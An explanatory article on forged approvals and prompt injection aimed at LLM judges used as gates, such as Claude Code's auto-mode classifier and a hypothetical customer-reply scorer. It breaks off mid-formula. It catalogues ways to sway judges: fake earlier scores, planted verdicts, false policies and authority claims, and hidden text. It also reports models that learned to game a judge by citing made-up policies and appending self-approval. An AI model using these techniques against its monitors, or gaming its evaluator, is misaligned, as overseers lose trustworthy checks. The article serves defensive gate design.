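# False claims of approval aimed at AI judges: how they work and how to build a gate that resists them

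## How an AI judge decides what passes

A judge model is a language model that scores, labels or compares content against stated criteria. An operator might give it a student's answer with a marking scheme and ask for a grade, or give it two chatbot replies and ask which is better. A judge model costs less than human raters and works faster. Because the criteria are in ordinary language, the operator can use the same model for a new task by rewriting the instructions. Researchers usually call the technique "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

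Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, write the judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples, earlier conversation), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the result. The judge gives an absolute score or label for one item, a comparison for two, and a ranking for more. Most of the trouble with false claims of approval begins because a working judge receives the items and the context as one run of text, although the formula separates them.

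### Where judges work, and when one becomes a gate

Grading is the oldest use of AI judges. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) lists education, academic peer review and large-scale checks of data quality among the areas where judges now grade. AI developers also use judges to grade a model's answers during training, and the model learns from the scores. In content moderation, a judge labels a post or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Code review is a more recent use. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that the internet infrastructure company built for its own engineers. Cloudflare also runs automated audits of the scripts that customers host on its network.

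AI judges have recently begun to approve actions as well as text. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer and used to ask the user before each risky one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of those requests, often without much attention. In auto mode, a judge model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides instead. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reported that auto mode was the default by August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it was still optional at first for enterprise customers and on the cloud platforms.

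The change in Claude Code is that the judge now serves as a gate, the point in a system where a judge's verdict decides whether content or an action passes. A researcher who collects scores in a spreadsheet has a judge but no gate, because a wrong score has no effect until someone acts on it. When a program acts on the score automatically, a wrong score can make it send an email or run a command. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns against letting a judge alone make any high-stakes decision, and Anthropic likewise does not offer auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

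### One decision, step by step

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft replies to customer e-mails from each customer's message and the company's help pages. A judge model then scores each draft from 0 to 10 for accuracy, tone and agreement with company policy. The company's program sends every draft that scores 7 or above to the customer and the rest to an employee. One draft deserves a 3 because it promises a refund that the policy rules out. It also contains a false claim that a reviewing model has already given it a 9.

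The program first builds the judge's input by pasting the customer's message and the draft into a template that sets out the criteria, the scale and the format for the judge's answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* prints a typical template for comparing two answers. It contains a line that assigns the judge its role, labelled slots for the question and both answers, four criteria scored from 1 to 5, a request for short justifications, and a fixed output format. The labels help the judge tell the parts apart, but they are only text, and nothing stops the pasted material from containing similar labels. Some systems lack even the labels. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found that WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, put the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the marking rules.

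Several people and programs have had a hand in this input by the time the judge receives it:

| Text in the judge's input | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Criteria, scale and output format | The company's engineers, and anyone else who can edit the template |
| The customer's message | The customer |
| Help pages supplied for reference | Company staff, and outsiders if the pages include comments or supplier material |
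| The draft reply | The drafting model, and indirectly anyone whose text it copied |

Untrusted content is any text in the judge's input that someone other than the gate's operator could have written. The customer's message is untrusted even though nearly all customers are honest. The draft is also untrusted, although the company runs the drafting model, because that model works from the customer's message and may copy a sentence from it into the reply. An item can also contain text that no human reader would notice. *Too Easily Fooled?* examines instructions hidden in an exam file, which a text-extraction program picks up but a teacher looking at the page would miss.

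The criteria need protection too. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which editing only the marking rules, without access to the model, cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, while its results on the usual validation sets stayed good. They also cite Maloyan and Namiot, who found that attacks through the judge's instructions succeeded, on average, 15 percentage points more often than attacks through the submitted content. Still, editing the rules requires access to the operator's system, while anyone who can submit an item can include a false approval in it.

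In Claude Code, Anthropic writes a fixed template for the judge's prompt, and the user or the user's organisation can fill three slots in it: which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. The program then adds the user's messages and the commands that the agent proposes. It removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue for its action, and the output of the agent's tools, because hostile text from web pages and files would enter there. The agent writes the proposed commands, so some untrusted content still reaches the judge.

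Once the input is complete, the judge returns its verdict, which is a score or label for the item being judged. Anthropic's judge first answers "yes" or "no", where "yes" means block, and only a "yes" sends the case to a slower stage in which the judge reasons before answering. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, used whole-number scores from 0 to 9. Other judges return several scores with a written justification for each. All of these judges generate the verdict as text, and the text in their input influences what they generate. Whoever wrote the draft can therefore influence the verdict, though they cannot write it themselves.

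The program now has to read the verdict, and it can misread it. Suppose the judge correctly gives the bad draft a 3, but first explains that it has disregarded the draft's mention of an earlier 9. A program that takes the first number it finds will record a 9 and pass the draft, even though the false claim didn't mislead the judge.

An AI judge sometimes returns no readable verdict. In the tests behind Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), researchers inserted 1,000 or more reassuring comments into malicious scripts, and some of the strongest models stopped following the required answer format and returned garbled text or refusals. The program that reads the verdict needs a rule for this case. If it treats a missing verdict as permission, an attacker can get through by confusing the judge instead of persuading it.

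A program can also read more than the single most likely answer. For training, Liu and colleagues used the expected score

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score $x$. Suppose the false sentence leaves the company's judge divided, with 40% on a score of 3 and 60% on a score of 9. A program that takes the likeliest score records a 9 and sends the draft. One that takes the expected score gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6 and holds it back. At 70% on the 9 the expected score is 7.2, and the draft goes out either way. Averaging blunts a partial effect, in other words, but it does nothing about a judge that gives the false sentence enough weight.

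Finally, the surrounding program compares the judge's score with the threshold, the minimum score needed to pass. Here the threshold is 7. The company's engineers set it in ordinary code, and no text in the draft can change it. The score is the only information about the draft that this code receives, so a false sentence can get a draft passed without raising its score all the way to the 9 that the sentence mentions. A draft that deserves a 3 needs four extra points, and one that deserves a 6 needs only one.

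### Forged approvals, commands and optimised text

The sentence in the draft is an attempt at prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input as data that the model treats as instruction or authority. Prompt injection is possible because, as described above, the criteria and the item arrive in one sequence and the model has no dependable way to tell who wrote which part. Most discussions of prompt injection concern instructions, but the sentence in the draft contains none. If it works, it does so because the model treats it as authoritative.

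A forged approval is a false statement, inside untrusted content, that an evaluator has scored, cleared or certified that content. It relies on the authority of an attestation, which is a statement by an identified party that it checked a particular item and reached a particular result. A genuine attestation for a draft would name the reviewer, identify the exact text reviewed and give the score. A forged approval can look identical, but the check it describes never happened.

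A genuine approval can mislead a judge as well as a forged one. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its judge had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the judge had recognised the danger but accepted what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence". For example, the user had asked the agent to tidy up a piece of work but had never agreed to the destructive command the agent chose. The approval was real but covered something else, which is why an attestation must, by definition, concern a particular item. The full system let through 17% of the 52 dangerous actions in this test, a small sample taken from real sessions.

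A forged approval is a false statement about an item's history, and someone with access to the company's records could disprove it. A command to the judge, such as an order to give a high score, is neither true nor false. Commands do work on judges. Al Masoud and colleagues, citing Maloyan and Namiot, report that a plain order to override the instructions worked better against all five models than one of the more elaborate techniques. But statements can also change a verdict without any order. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept 1,520 responses unchanged and added one sentence telling three judges what a low score would mean for the model under evaluation. Detection of unsafe content fell by as much as 9.8 percentage points. The added sentence was in the judge's own instructions and described consequences rather than an earlier approval, so the result supports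 the general point but gives no estimate for the customer-reply gate.

Other attacks use text with no relevant meaning. An attacker runs an automated search for a string that raises the score. In one study in the same survey, Raina and colleagues ran this search on a small open model. They found phrases as short as four words that also pushed larger judges towards their top scores, whatever the quality of the text. Such a phrase makes no claim that anyone could check, and it often makes no sense to a human reader.

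A filter that looks for orders addressed to the judge will miss a sentence that only reports a score. Raina and colleagues tried to detect their attack phrases by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is to a language model. They had moderate success, with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, where 1 is perfect. There is little reason to expect the same success against forged approvals, because a sentence like "a reviewer scored this" is ordinary in a business document.

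Real attempts usually combine several types. In March 2026 Cloudflare found a script containing thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, that assured AI code reviewers the code was legitimate and harmless. The comments combined direct address to the judge, false statements of fact and repetition. They were not quite forged approvals as defined above, because they contained no claim that an evaluator had cleared the code.

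The mixture can also arise without a human writing it. Liu and colleagues trained language models to score well with a judge. Early trials had produced manipulative answers, so they added a rule and formatting safeguards to the scoring prompt. Models trained with the stronger kind of judge, one that reasons before scoring, still learned to refuse the user's request, cite a made-up usage policy, and append their own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. On a public test of creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small model trained this way beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The appended assessment comes close to a forged approval because it puts a favourable evaluation inside the content being judged. The customer-reply company's own drafting model could therefore produce the false 9 if the company trains it on the judge's scores.

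## What a false claim of approval looks like

A reviewer can recognise a forged approval by asking what the judge would have to believe for the passage to help the item pass. Attackers can phrase a claim in many ways, but only a few beliefs help them: that someone has already scored the item, that the judge has already given its answer, that the rules are looser than they are, that a person with authority has cleared the item, or that there is nothing left to evaluate. The company that runs the gate usually has a record that shows whether the claim is true, but the judge usually does not see it.

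### Five kinds of false claim

The 9 in the customer-reply draft is presented as a score from an earlier evaluation that never took place. The claim works by influencing the judge's own score, and it succeeds if that score reaches the threshold. An earlier score is little reason for suspicion, because many legitimate systems put one in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), a study from the communications company Infobip, describes how this happens. A program may attach the old score to a revised draft, pass one stage's label to the next, or give a judge the result of its own previous round.

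The company could expose the false 9 by checking its log of judge calls, which has no entry for this draft. The workflow can also rule the claim out, because a reply that had earned a 9 would already have gone to the customer, unless some other stage also scores drafts. Kapetanovic and colleagues used similar reasoning when they tested the effect of earlier scores. They included only scores below the passing mark, since accepted work does not come back for another evaluation. Seven of the eight judges gave the same texts lower marks when the prompt included a low earlier score, but the researchers did not measure how much a high one would raise them, which limits what the study shows about forgeries.

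A draft can also contain a passage with a score and a short justification, made to look as if the judge wrote it. The judge may mistake the passage for an answer it has already given and repeat the score. Even if the judge only quotes the passage in its justification, the program may misread the quoted score as the verdict and send out the bad draft.

The program can tell who wrote a verdict without reading the passage, because it handles both what goes to the judge and what comes back. It should look for the verdict only in the judge's reply, accept exactly one complete record, and hold the draft if it finds two. It should also work out pass or fail itself from the score. In the Infobip study, the judges returned both a score and a yes or no on acceptance, but the researchers ignored the yes or no and counted an answer as accepted only if it scored at least 4 out of 5. They also moved 18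 out-of-range scores to the nearest end of the 0-to-5 scale, which hardly matters among 185,271 valid responses. In a gate, the same step would turn a 9 copied from a forged approval into a 5, the top mark, so a gate should treat an out-of-range score as a missing verdict.

Some passages misstate the criteria that the program put in the judge's input, rather than the draft's history. The draft might contain a claim that the company now refunds late orders, that its refund policy does not apply to long-standing customers, or that 2 is a passing score. In the customer-reply gate, a false policy is more dangerous than a false threshold. If the judge accepts the false policy, it can describe the promised refund accurately and still award an 8. A false threshold has no direct effect here, because the company's code applies the real one. It would matter if the judge returned "pass" or "fail" instead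 of a number, because the judge would then apply the threshold itself.

To expose a false rule, the program has to check it against the stored policy, which it can do if the judge must name the rule behind its score. How sensible a rule sounds is a poor guide to whether it exists. Ding and colleagues misled a judge with edited marking rules and asked independent evaluators to rate the rules. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the evaluators consistently rated the edited versions above the originals. Ding and colleagues were altering the operator's own rules, but an attacker can write an equally plausible false rule into a draft. A model can do the same, as when the models Liu and colleagues trained learned to cite a made-up usage policy.

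A false claim that a person, a company or a safety team has cleared something often includes no score. The falsehood is that someone with the power to make an exception has made one. For example, a draft might falsely claim that the refunds manager approved this customer's refund. The judge may see that the refund breaks the policy but allow it as an authorised exception, much as Anthropic's judge recognised dangerous actions and allowed them anyway. The claim affects how much weight the judge gives to a fault it has already found. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text that combined a claim of compliance clearance with other false claims. The group knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

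If the refunds manager did approve the refund, the company's order system should have an entry with the order number and the amount. The program should search for that entry using the order number from its own data, not a link or reference number in the draft, because someone who invented the approval could have invented those too. A missing entry doesn't prove that the claim is false, since the manager may have agreed by telephone and recorded nothing. The program should therefore hold the draft until an employee can find out.

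A passage can also falsely suggest that the draft has ended, or that the judge has finished evaluating it, and that whatever follows belongs to another task. It targets the boundary between the draft and the rest of the judge's input, which is marked only by text labels. If the refund promise comes after such a passage, the judge might score only the harmless first half of the draft, or return a short acknowledgement with no score.

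The program can easily catch a missing score if it keeps the draft's status as "waiting" until it receives a valid verdict. A verdict on half a draft is harder to catch because it looks normal. The program has the whole draft, so it could ask the judge to return the last few words along with the score and compare them with the original. A mismatch would show that the judge had stopped early, but this check can't prove that the judge weighed everything before those words.

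### Where the text can enter

In the simplest case, the person who submits the item writes the claim into it. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from a software security non-profit, describes a job applicant who splits planted text into pieces within a résumé. The pieces influence the model in combination, so a filter that examines each part of the résumé separately could miss them. The guidance also covers text inside an image, which a filter for written text would not examine.

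Judges and drafting models also read material that nobody submitted, such as web pages and the results of software tools. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other databases for planted text aimed at AI systems, and confirmed 15,387 cases. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the page's code and headers that the server sends with it. In the data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, site operators had planted 81% of the cases and visitors' posts accounted for less than 2%, so a company that screened only the user comments on the pages it retrieves would miss almost all of this text. The figures are good evidence of where people plant text, but they give no estimate of how many forged approvals there are, because the search looked for phrases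 typical of commands and 99% of the confirmed cases were attempts to override the model's task.

Documents can also hide text from human readers, as in the exam file mentioned earlier. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic type. Text extraction discards colour and size, so an employee spot-checking submissions has to read the extracted text to find the hidden sentence.

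Software is another convenient place for a false claim of approval. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so a false comment never causes an error that would draw attention to it. Programmers also write a description for each pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code, and often describe their testing there. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises experiments by other researchers in which false safety claims in comments and misleading pull-request text swayed AI reviewers.

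A claim can also reach the judge in a message from another AI agent, which may omit its source. Suppose a customer writes, falsely but perhaps in good faith, that a manager has promised a refund. The drafting model then adds a note for the judge that a manager has approved the refund. Because the note comes from the company's own system and is written in its usual style, the judge cannot tell that the claim began with the customer.

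Ordinary errors can also give a judge a false claim of approval. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 219 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. Human reviewers had labelled all of them either "drifting" or prohibited. The researchers gave each message to GPT-4.1 with a wrong label, presented as an earlier result. The model had judged 167 of the messages correctly without this information, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them. Where the planted label was "compliant", the judge in effect received a false approval from an earlier stage of the same system.

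### Honest content that mentions an evaluation

Plenty of honest content reports an evaluation. Authors who resubmit a paper may quote its earlier reviews, and a pull request may include the result of a security scan. A draft reply may truthfully mention that a manager approved the refund.

Three pull requests might contain the same sentence saying that a security scan found no problems. In the first case, the scan ran on exactly the code under review. In the second, it ran last week, and the programmer has since changed two files. In the third, nobody ran a scan. A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart from the sentence alone, but can do so by checking the scanning service's log if it records which version of the code each scan covered.

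Filters based on wording flag many harmless passages even when they look for commands, which have more distinctive phrasing than a report of a test result. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. In Common Crawl, they confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches (43%) as real cases. The benign matches included tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection. To identify these, the researchers examined the surrounding text and its position in the page, and often opened the page in a browser. A search for passages that mention a successful review would presumably turn up a larger share of honest text.

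Attackers also have a reason to sound ordinary. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which blunt attempts to bias AI code reviewers sometimes backfired because they raised suspicion. A filter that catches only blunt attempts would miss the careful ones, which read like an honest programmer's notes.

Liu and Gao's experiment gives the clearest evidence that wording alone doesn't reveal whether a claim is false. They studied AI reviewers that look for security flaws with the help of static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. The analyser wrote notes on each risky operation, including which safety checks protected it. The researchers then wrote false notes about the same operations in the same format. A false assurance might cite a particular line as a safety check when that line did something else. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms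 in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

Liu and Gao then asked deepseek-chat, in a separate step, to check every claim against the code. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones, so it could tell most of them apart once it compared each claim with the relevant lines. The researchers ran this check with only one model and had designed the false claims to be refutable from the code, so real errors may be harder to find.

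A reviewer can check a claim about an item's contents by reading the item, but not a claim about its history. If a note cites line 40 as the place where the program limits the length of an input, the reviewer can read line 40. To find out whether a scan ran on the code, or whether a manager approved the refund in a draft reply, the reviewer needs the scanning service's log or the order system. A false claim does not establish an attack, since, as Liu and Gao point out, a wrong guarantee can also come from a faulty analysis or an out-of-date result. The gate should refuse to rely on the claim in any of these cases, but the company should not accuse the programmer of forgery just because the claim was false.

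Deleting every favourable statement would remove useful information as well as forgeries. When Liu and Gao removed the reassuring parts from a set of true notes, deepseek-chat's detection of real flaws fell by 10 percentage points. How much a particular gate loses depends on its criteria. The customer-reply judge doesn't need an earlier score of 9 because it can assess the draft itself, so the gate can ignore all such scores, true or false. But a manager's refund authorisation can change whether the reply agrees with policy, so the program has to find the decision in the order system, or verify a signed record of it, before the judge relies on it.

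## Why a judge gives weight to an approval it did not give

The judge in the customer-reply gate can't check whether a reviewer really gave the draft a 9, but a sentence claiming so can still raise the score the judge gives. This has several causes, and researchers have measured some much better than others.

### Criteria and content in one sequence

The single sequence in which the criteria and the item reach the judge consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Al Masoud and colleagues write the score that a judge model $M$ gives to a possible verdict $y_j$ as

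$$S_\theta(y_j \mid x, C) = f_M(y_j, x, C)$$

where $x$ is the item, $C$ is the context and $f_M$ is a function that the model computes over the two joined together. The judge returns the verdict with the highest score. The draft's tokens enter the same calculation as the tokens of the criteria, so a sentence in the draft can affect the verdict just as a sentence from the company's engineers can.

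Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent their judges the criteria, a user's question and two answers in one message. A line of text before and after each answer marked its start and end. After the second answer, the researchers added a one-sentence claim that most people preferred one of the two, to test the influence of popular opinion. Nothing in the message identified who had written that sentence.

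Dividing the input into fields doesn't solve the problem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In one format, the question, each answer and the added sentence had separate fields. The researchers called a model biased if the added text changed clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100, not counting those that changed by chance. The claimed majority biased seven of the eight models with separate fields and five with the ordinary layout. But the field for the added sentence was labelled only as a note, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model is told who wrote each part.

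An operator can add labels that name the author, but a label is also text, and a judge may believe a false one. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled answers as the work of an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown author, then swapped the labels. On a set of everyday questions, swapping "human" and "unknown" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 7% towards whichever answer had the "human" label, and the "expert" label had a stronger effect. On creative writing, swapping "human" and "language model" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22%. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, but the marks that identify the source are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text.

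### Earlier scores and labels

Anchoring occurs when a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it. In the classic experiment, which Kapetanovic and colleagues retell, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what share of the United Nations' members were African. The estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65.

To look for the same effect in judges, Kapetanovic and colleagues had their eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 using three versions of the prompt. The first gave no history, the second called the text a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a failing earlier score. The researchers ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings. The version with the earlier score lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41 compared with no history, while Llama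 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect also varied with the kind of text, with an average fall across all eight judges of 0.05 for code review and 0.34 for factual answers.

It is less clear that the number itself was responsible. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, adding an earlier score to the prompt cut the probability of a 5 from 93% to almost nothing, and a score of 1.0 had about the same effect as a 3.9. The record of a failed attempt may have been enough. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's mark rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. All the earlier scores were failing ones, so that slope is the study's closest evidence of what a forged 9 might do.

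Wrong labels also tended to remain uncorrected on review. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that an older model had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of them when it did not see the old label, but only 11% when the prompt included it.

Even the approval of a different item can affect a judge's decision. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports experiments in which a model saw past cases before deciding a new one. Whatever the facts of the past cases, the model approved the new case most often when their recorded outcome was "approve" and least often when it was "deny". But when the model saw close variants of the new case that deserved approval, with no recorded outcome, its approval rate was 22 percentage points lower than when the lookup returned nothing, possibly because the new case looked weak beside them. A false claim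 that similar replies have already passed would supply the favourable outcome without the facts that might offset it.

### Tools and records

Liu and Gao describe a study by Shahriar and colleagues that comes close to testing the effect of a forged approval. Shahriar's group told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code as safe or as vulnerable. All eight were susceptible to the label, which mainly changed how readily they flagged code and had less effect on how well they distinguished safe code from vulnerable code.

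In Liu and Gao's experiment of 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws compared with true notes about the same operations, by 11 percentage points for deepseek-chat and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. A false alarm prompts the model to look for the supposedly missing safety check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it no reason to look. A claim of approval is an assurance, the kind of statement these models checked least.

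*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested how records affect judges' decisions. The judges checked whether an answer cited a technical standard that was still in force. Each judge saw the title, date and abstract of an older standard and a newer one, and could often infer that the newer one had replaced the older. Some prompts also included a line from a record of replacements. For 24 answers that cited an outdated standard, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly reported the old standard as in force. They then changed the line's wording or heading. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

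| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", under the heading of an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Three of the judges could evidently find most of the outdated citations, because they did so again when the prompt cast doubt on the record. When they saw an authoritative line, they passed many of the same answers. Even the true statement that no replacement was on record had much the same effect. By analogy, a draft might sway a judge without an outright lie, by mentioning only that nobody has objected to it.

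Trusting a record is often sensible. With a complete and correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations, more than any of them caught from the documents alone. The warnings did not make the judges better at weighing the record. When the line appeared as an unverified note, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 10 of 48 valid citations, about as many as the 8 it objected to with no record, so it seems to have gone back to ignoring the record. The study covers one collection of documents. It also placed the line in the part of the prompt that the operator controls, so a forged approval inside a draft might carry less weight.

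Some studies found less deference. Shah and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who found that judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. Liu and Gao cite Thornton, who found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test with 100 code samples. Deference depends on the task and the form of the claim, and nobody has yet explained why it appears in some settings and not others.

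### Citations and reported majorities

Older findings on authority and popularity need revising for current judges. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues reran a well-known set of bias tests on two judges from the time of the original study and five from 2026. Each test started from a question with a better and a worse answer. The majority test used 439 questions and added a claim that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

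Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred by chance:

$$E = CR - RR$$

$CR$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives the identical prompt again, and $RR$ is the share that stay the same when the prompt includes the claim. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same verdict 96% of the time on the identical prompt and 90% of the time when the prompt claimed a majority, so $E$ is 6 in 100. For the other 2026 judges, $E$ ranged from 1 to 6 in 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, changed 15 in 100 verdicts. In the one reply the researchers print, Sonnet mentioned the claimed majority and dismissed it as irrelevant to accuracy.

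Invented citations made the 2026 judges much less likely to choose an answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 12 percentage points more often when it carried an invented source, but all five newer judges chose it 14 to 36 points less often. They also chose the better answer less often when it carried the citation. Some of the inventions were easy to doubt, such as a remark about birds leaving the nest attributed to Nelson Mandela, so the test doesn't show how the newer judges would treat a dull, plausible false reference of the kind a competent forger would write.

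Most of these cues mainly affect close decisions. In most of the tests on typed decision models, the added text reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. Adding invented citations to the better answer and rewriting an answer in an emotional tone also reversed confident verdicts. This suggests that a false 9 is most dangerous to the customer-reply gate when the judge already finds the draft hard to score.

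### Context Over Content

*Context Over Content* (Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) is the experiment mentioned earlier in which judges read about the consequences of their verdicts. The researchers took prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test how chatbots handle harmful requests, and from MT-Bench, which contains general questions. For each benchmark, they assembled equal numbers of good responses, subtly harmful or flawed ones, refusals, and openly harmful ones. The three sets had 1,520 responses in total.

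Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. Each did this under four conditions, for 18,240 judgments in all. The baseline instructions did not mention consequences. The other three conditions each added one: that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down for good, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

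On HarmBench, verdicts changed most for the subtly harmful responses. The R1 judge labelled 33.1% of them unsafe at baseline and 23.3% after reading that high scores would lead to wide deployment. The researchers had expected that sentence to make judges stricter. With the same sentence, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 38.7% to 31.3% and Qwen's from 38.7% to 34.7%. For openly harmful responses on HarmBench, the rate never fell by more than 5.3 percentage points. This again fits the idea that context matters most in close cases.

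The shift towards leniency is less uniform than it first appears. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 combinations on the two safety benchmarks as lenient, but they include combinations with no change. In their detailed results, the share of responses labelled unsafe fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Qwen became more lenient on HarmBench, by 2.7 points on average, and very slightly stricter on WildGuard. Some of the falls are also improvements, because the judge stopped mislabelling good responses as unsafe. The three conditions also share a single baseline run, so if that run happened to be strict, all three would look lenient. A tendency towards leniency remains after these corrections, but it is modest and depends on the benchmark.

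The R1 judge's written reasoning did not reveal the influence. The researchers searched it for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment and general consequences, and reported no match in 4,560 judgments, though their detailed results cover only about 3,460. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", so one would expect a few accidental matches in thousands of passages about harmful content. Finding none is a reason to check by hand that the search worked.

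In Shah and colleagues' experiment, most of the outdated citations that the judges missed passed without comment. When the researchers added a way to report that the record and the documents disagreed, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other three judges used it for at most 3. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts, but the earlier reply format gave it no way to report them. A justification that doesn't mention the false 9 is therefore only weak evidence that the 9 had no influence.

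### Weaknesses that judges share

The customer-reply company may well use one model both to draft replies and to judge them. A false claim in a customer's message that misled the model as drafter could also mislead it as judge. A judge from another supplier may help, but probably less than hoped. In Lukassen and colleagues' analysis of which prompts reversed verdicts, the effects of individual prompts on the typed decision models and on the 2026 judges correlated at 0.95, although the judges came from several companies. Some of that agreement may come from poor test items, since rewriting an answer can change more than its tone.

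Shared errors weaken a common remedy, which is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), extra votes added little because judges tended to fail on the same items. The paper describes this with a correlation $\rho$ between the judges' errors and a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of an error varies from item to item. Suppose, for illustration, that a false 9 fools each judge one time in ten. If their errors were independent, a majority of three judges would be wrong 2.8% of the time. With $\rho = 0.5$, the same model gives 8.8%, only slightly better than the 10% error rate of a single judge.

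If a judge's base model is vulnerable, the judge could be too, and the developer should test for it. Some people go further and argue that any such judge is vulnerable, but that depends on how the developer made it. The base model is the general model that a developer turns into a judge by giving it instructions or training it further. If the developer only adds instructions, the judge is the same model, so a text that deceives the base model is good reason to think that some text could deceive the judge. It might not be the same text, because the instructions change the context. Further training may have removed the weakness or made it worse.

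It does not establish how often the judge will fail. Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Lukassen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B as an ordinary judge on the same prompts. The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each kind of added or rewritten text changed, beyond those expected to change by chance.

| Change to the prompt | Qwen3.8-27B | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
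|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Padding in the better answer | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 35 | 29 | 29 |

The derived models were about four times as sensitive to a claimed majority as their base model, but less sensitive to padding and tone. The researchers could not tell whether the extra training, the form of the request or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference. Testing only the base model would have badly underestimated the effect of a claimed majority on either derived judge, so success rates have to come from tests of the judge itself, with its own instructions.

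### How far a claim should move a judge

A claim of approval is evidence only to the extent that acceptable items carry it more often than unacceptable ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $A$ mean that a draft is acceptable and $K$ that it contains a claim of approval. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid K)}{P(\text{not } A \mid K)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(K \mid A)}{P(K \mid \text{not } A)}$$

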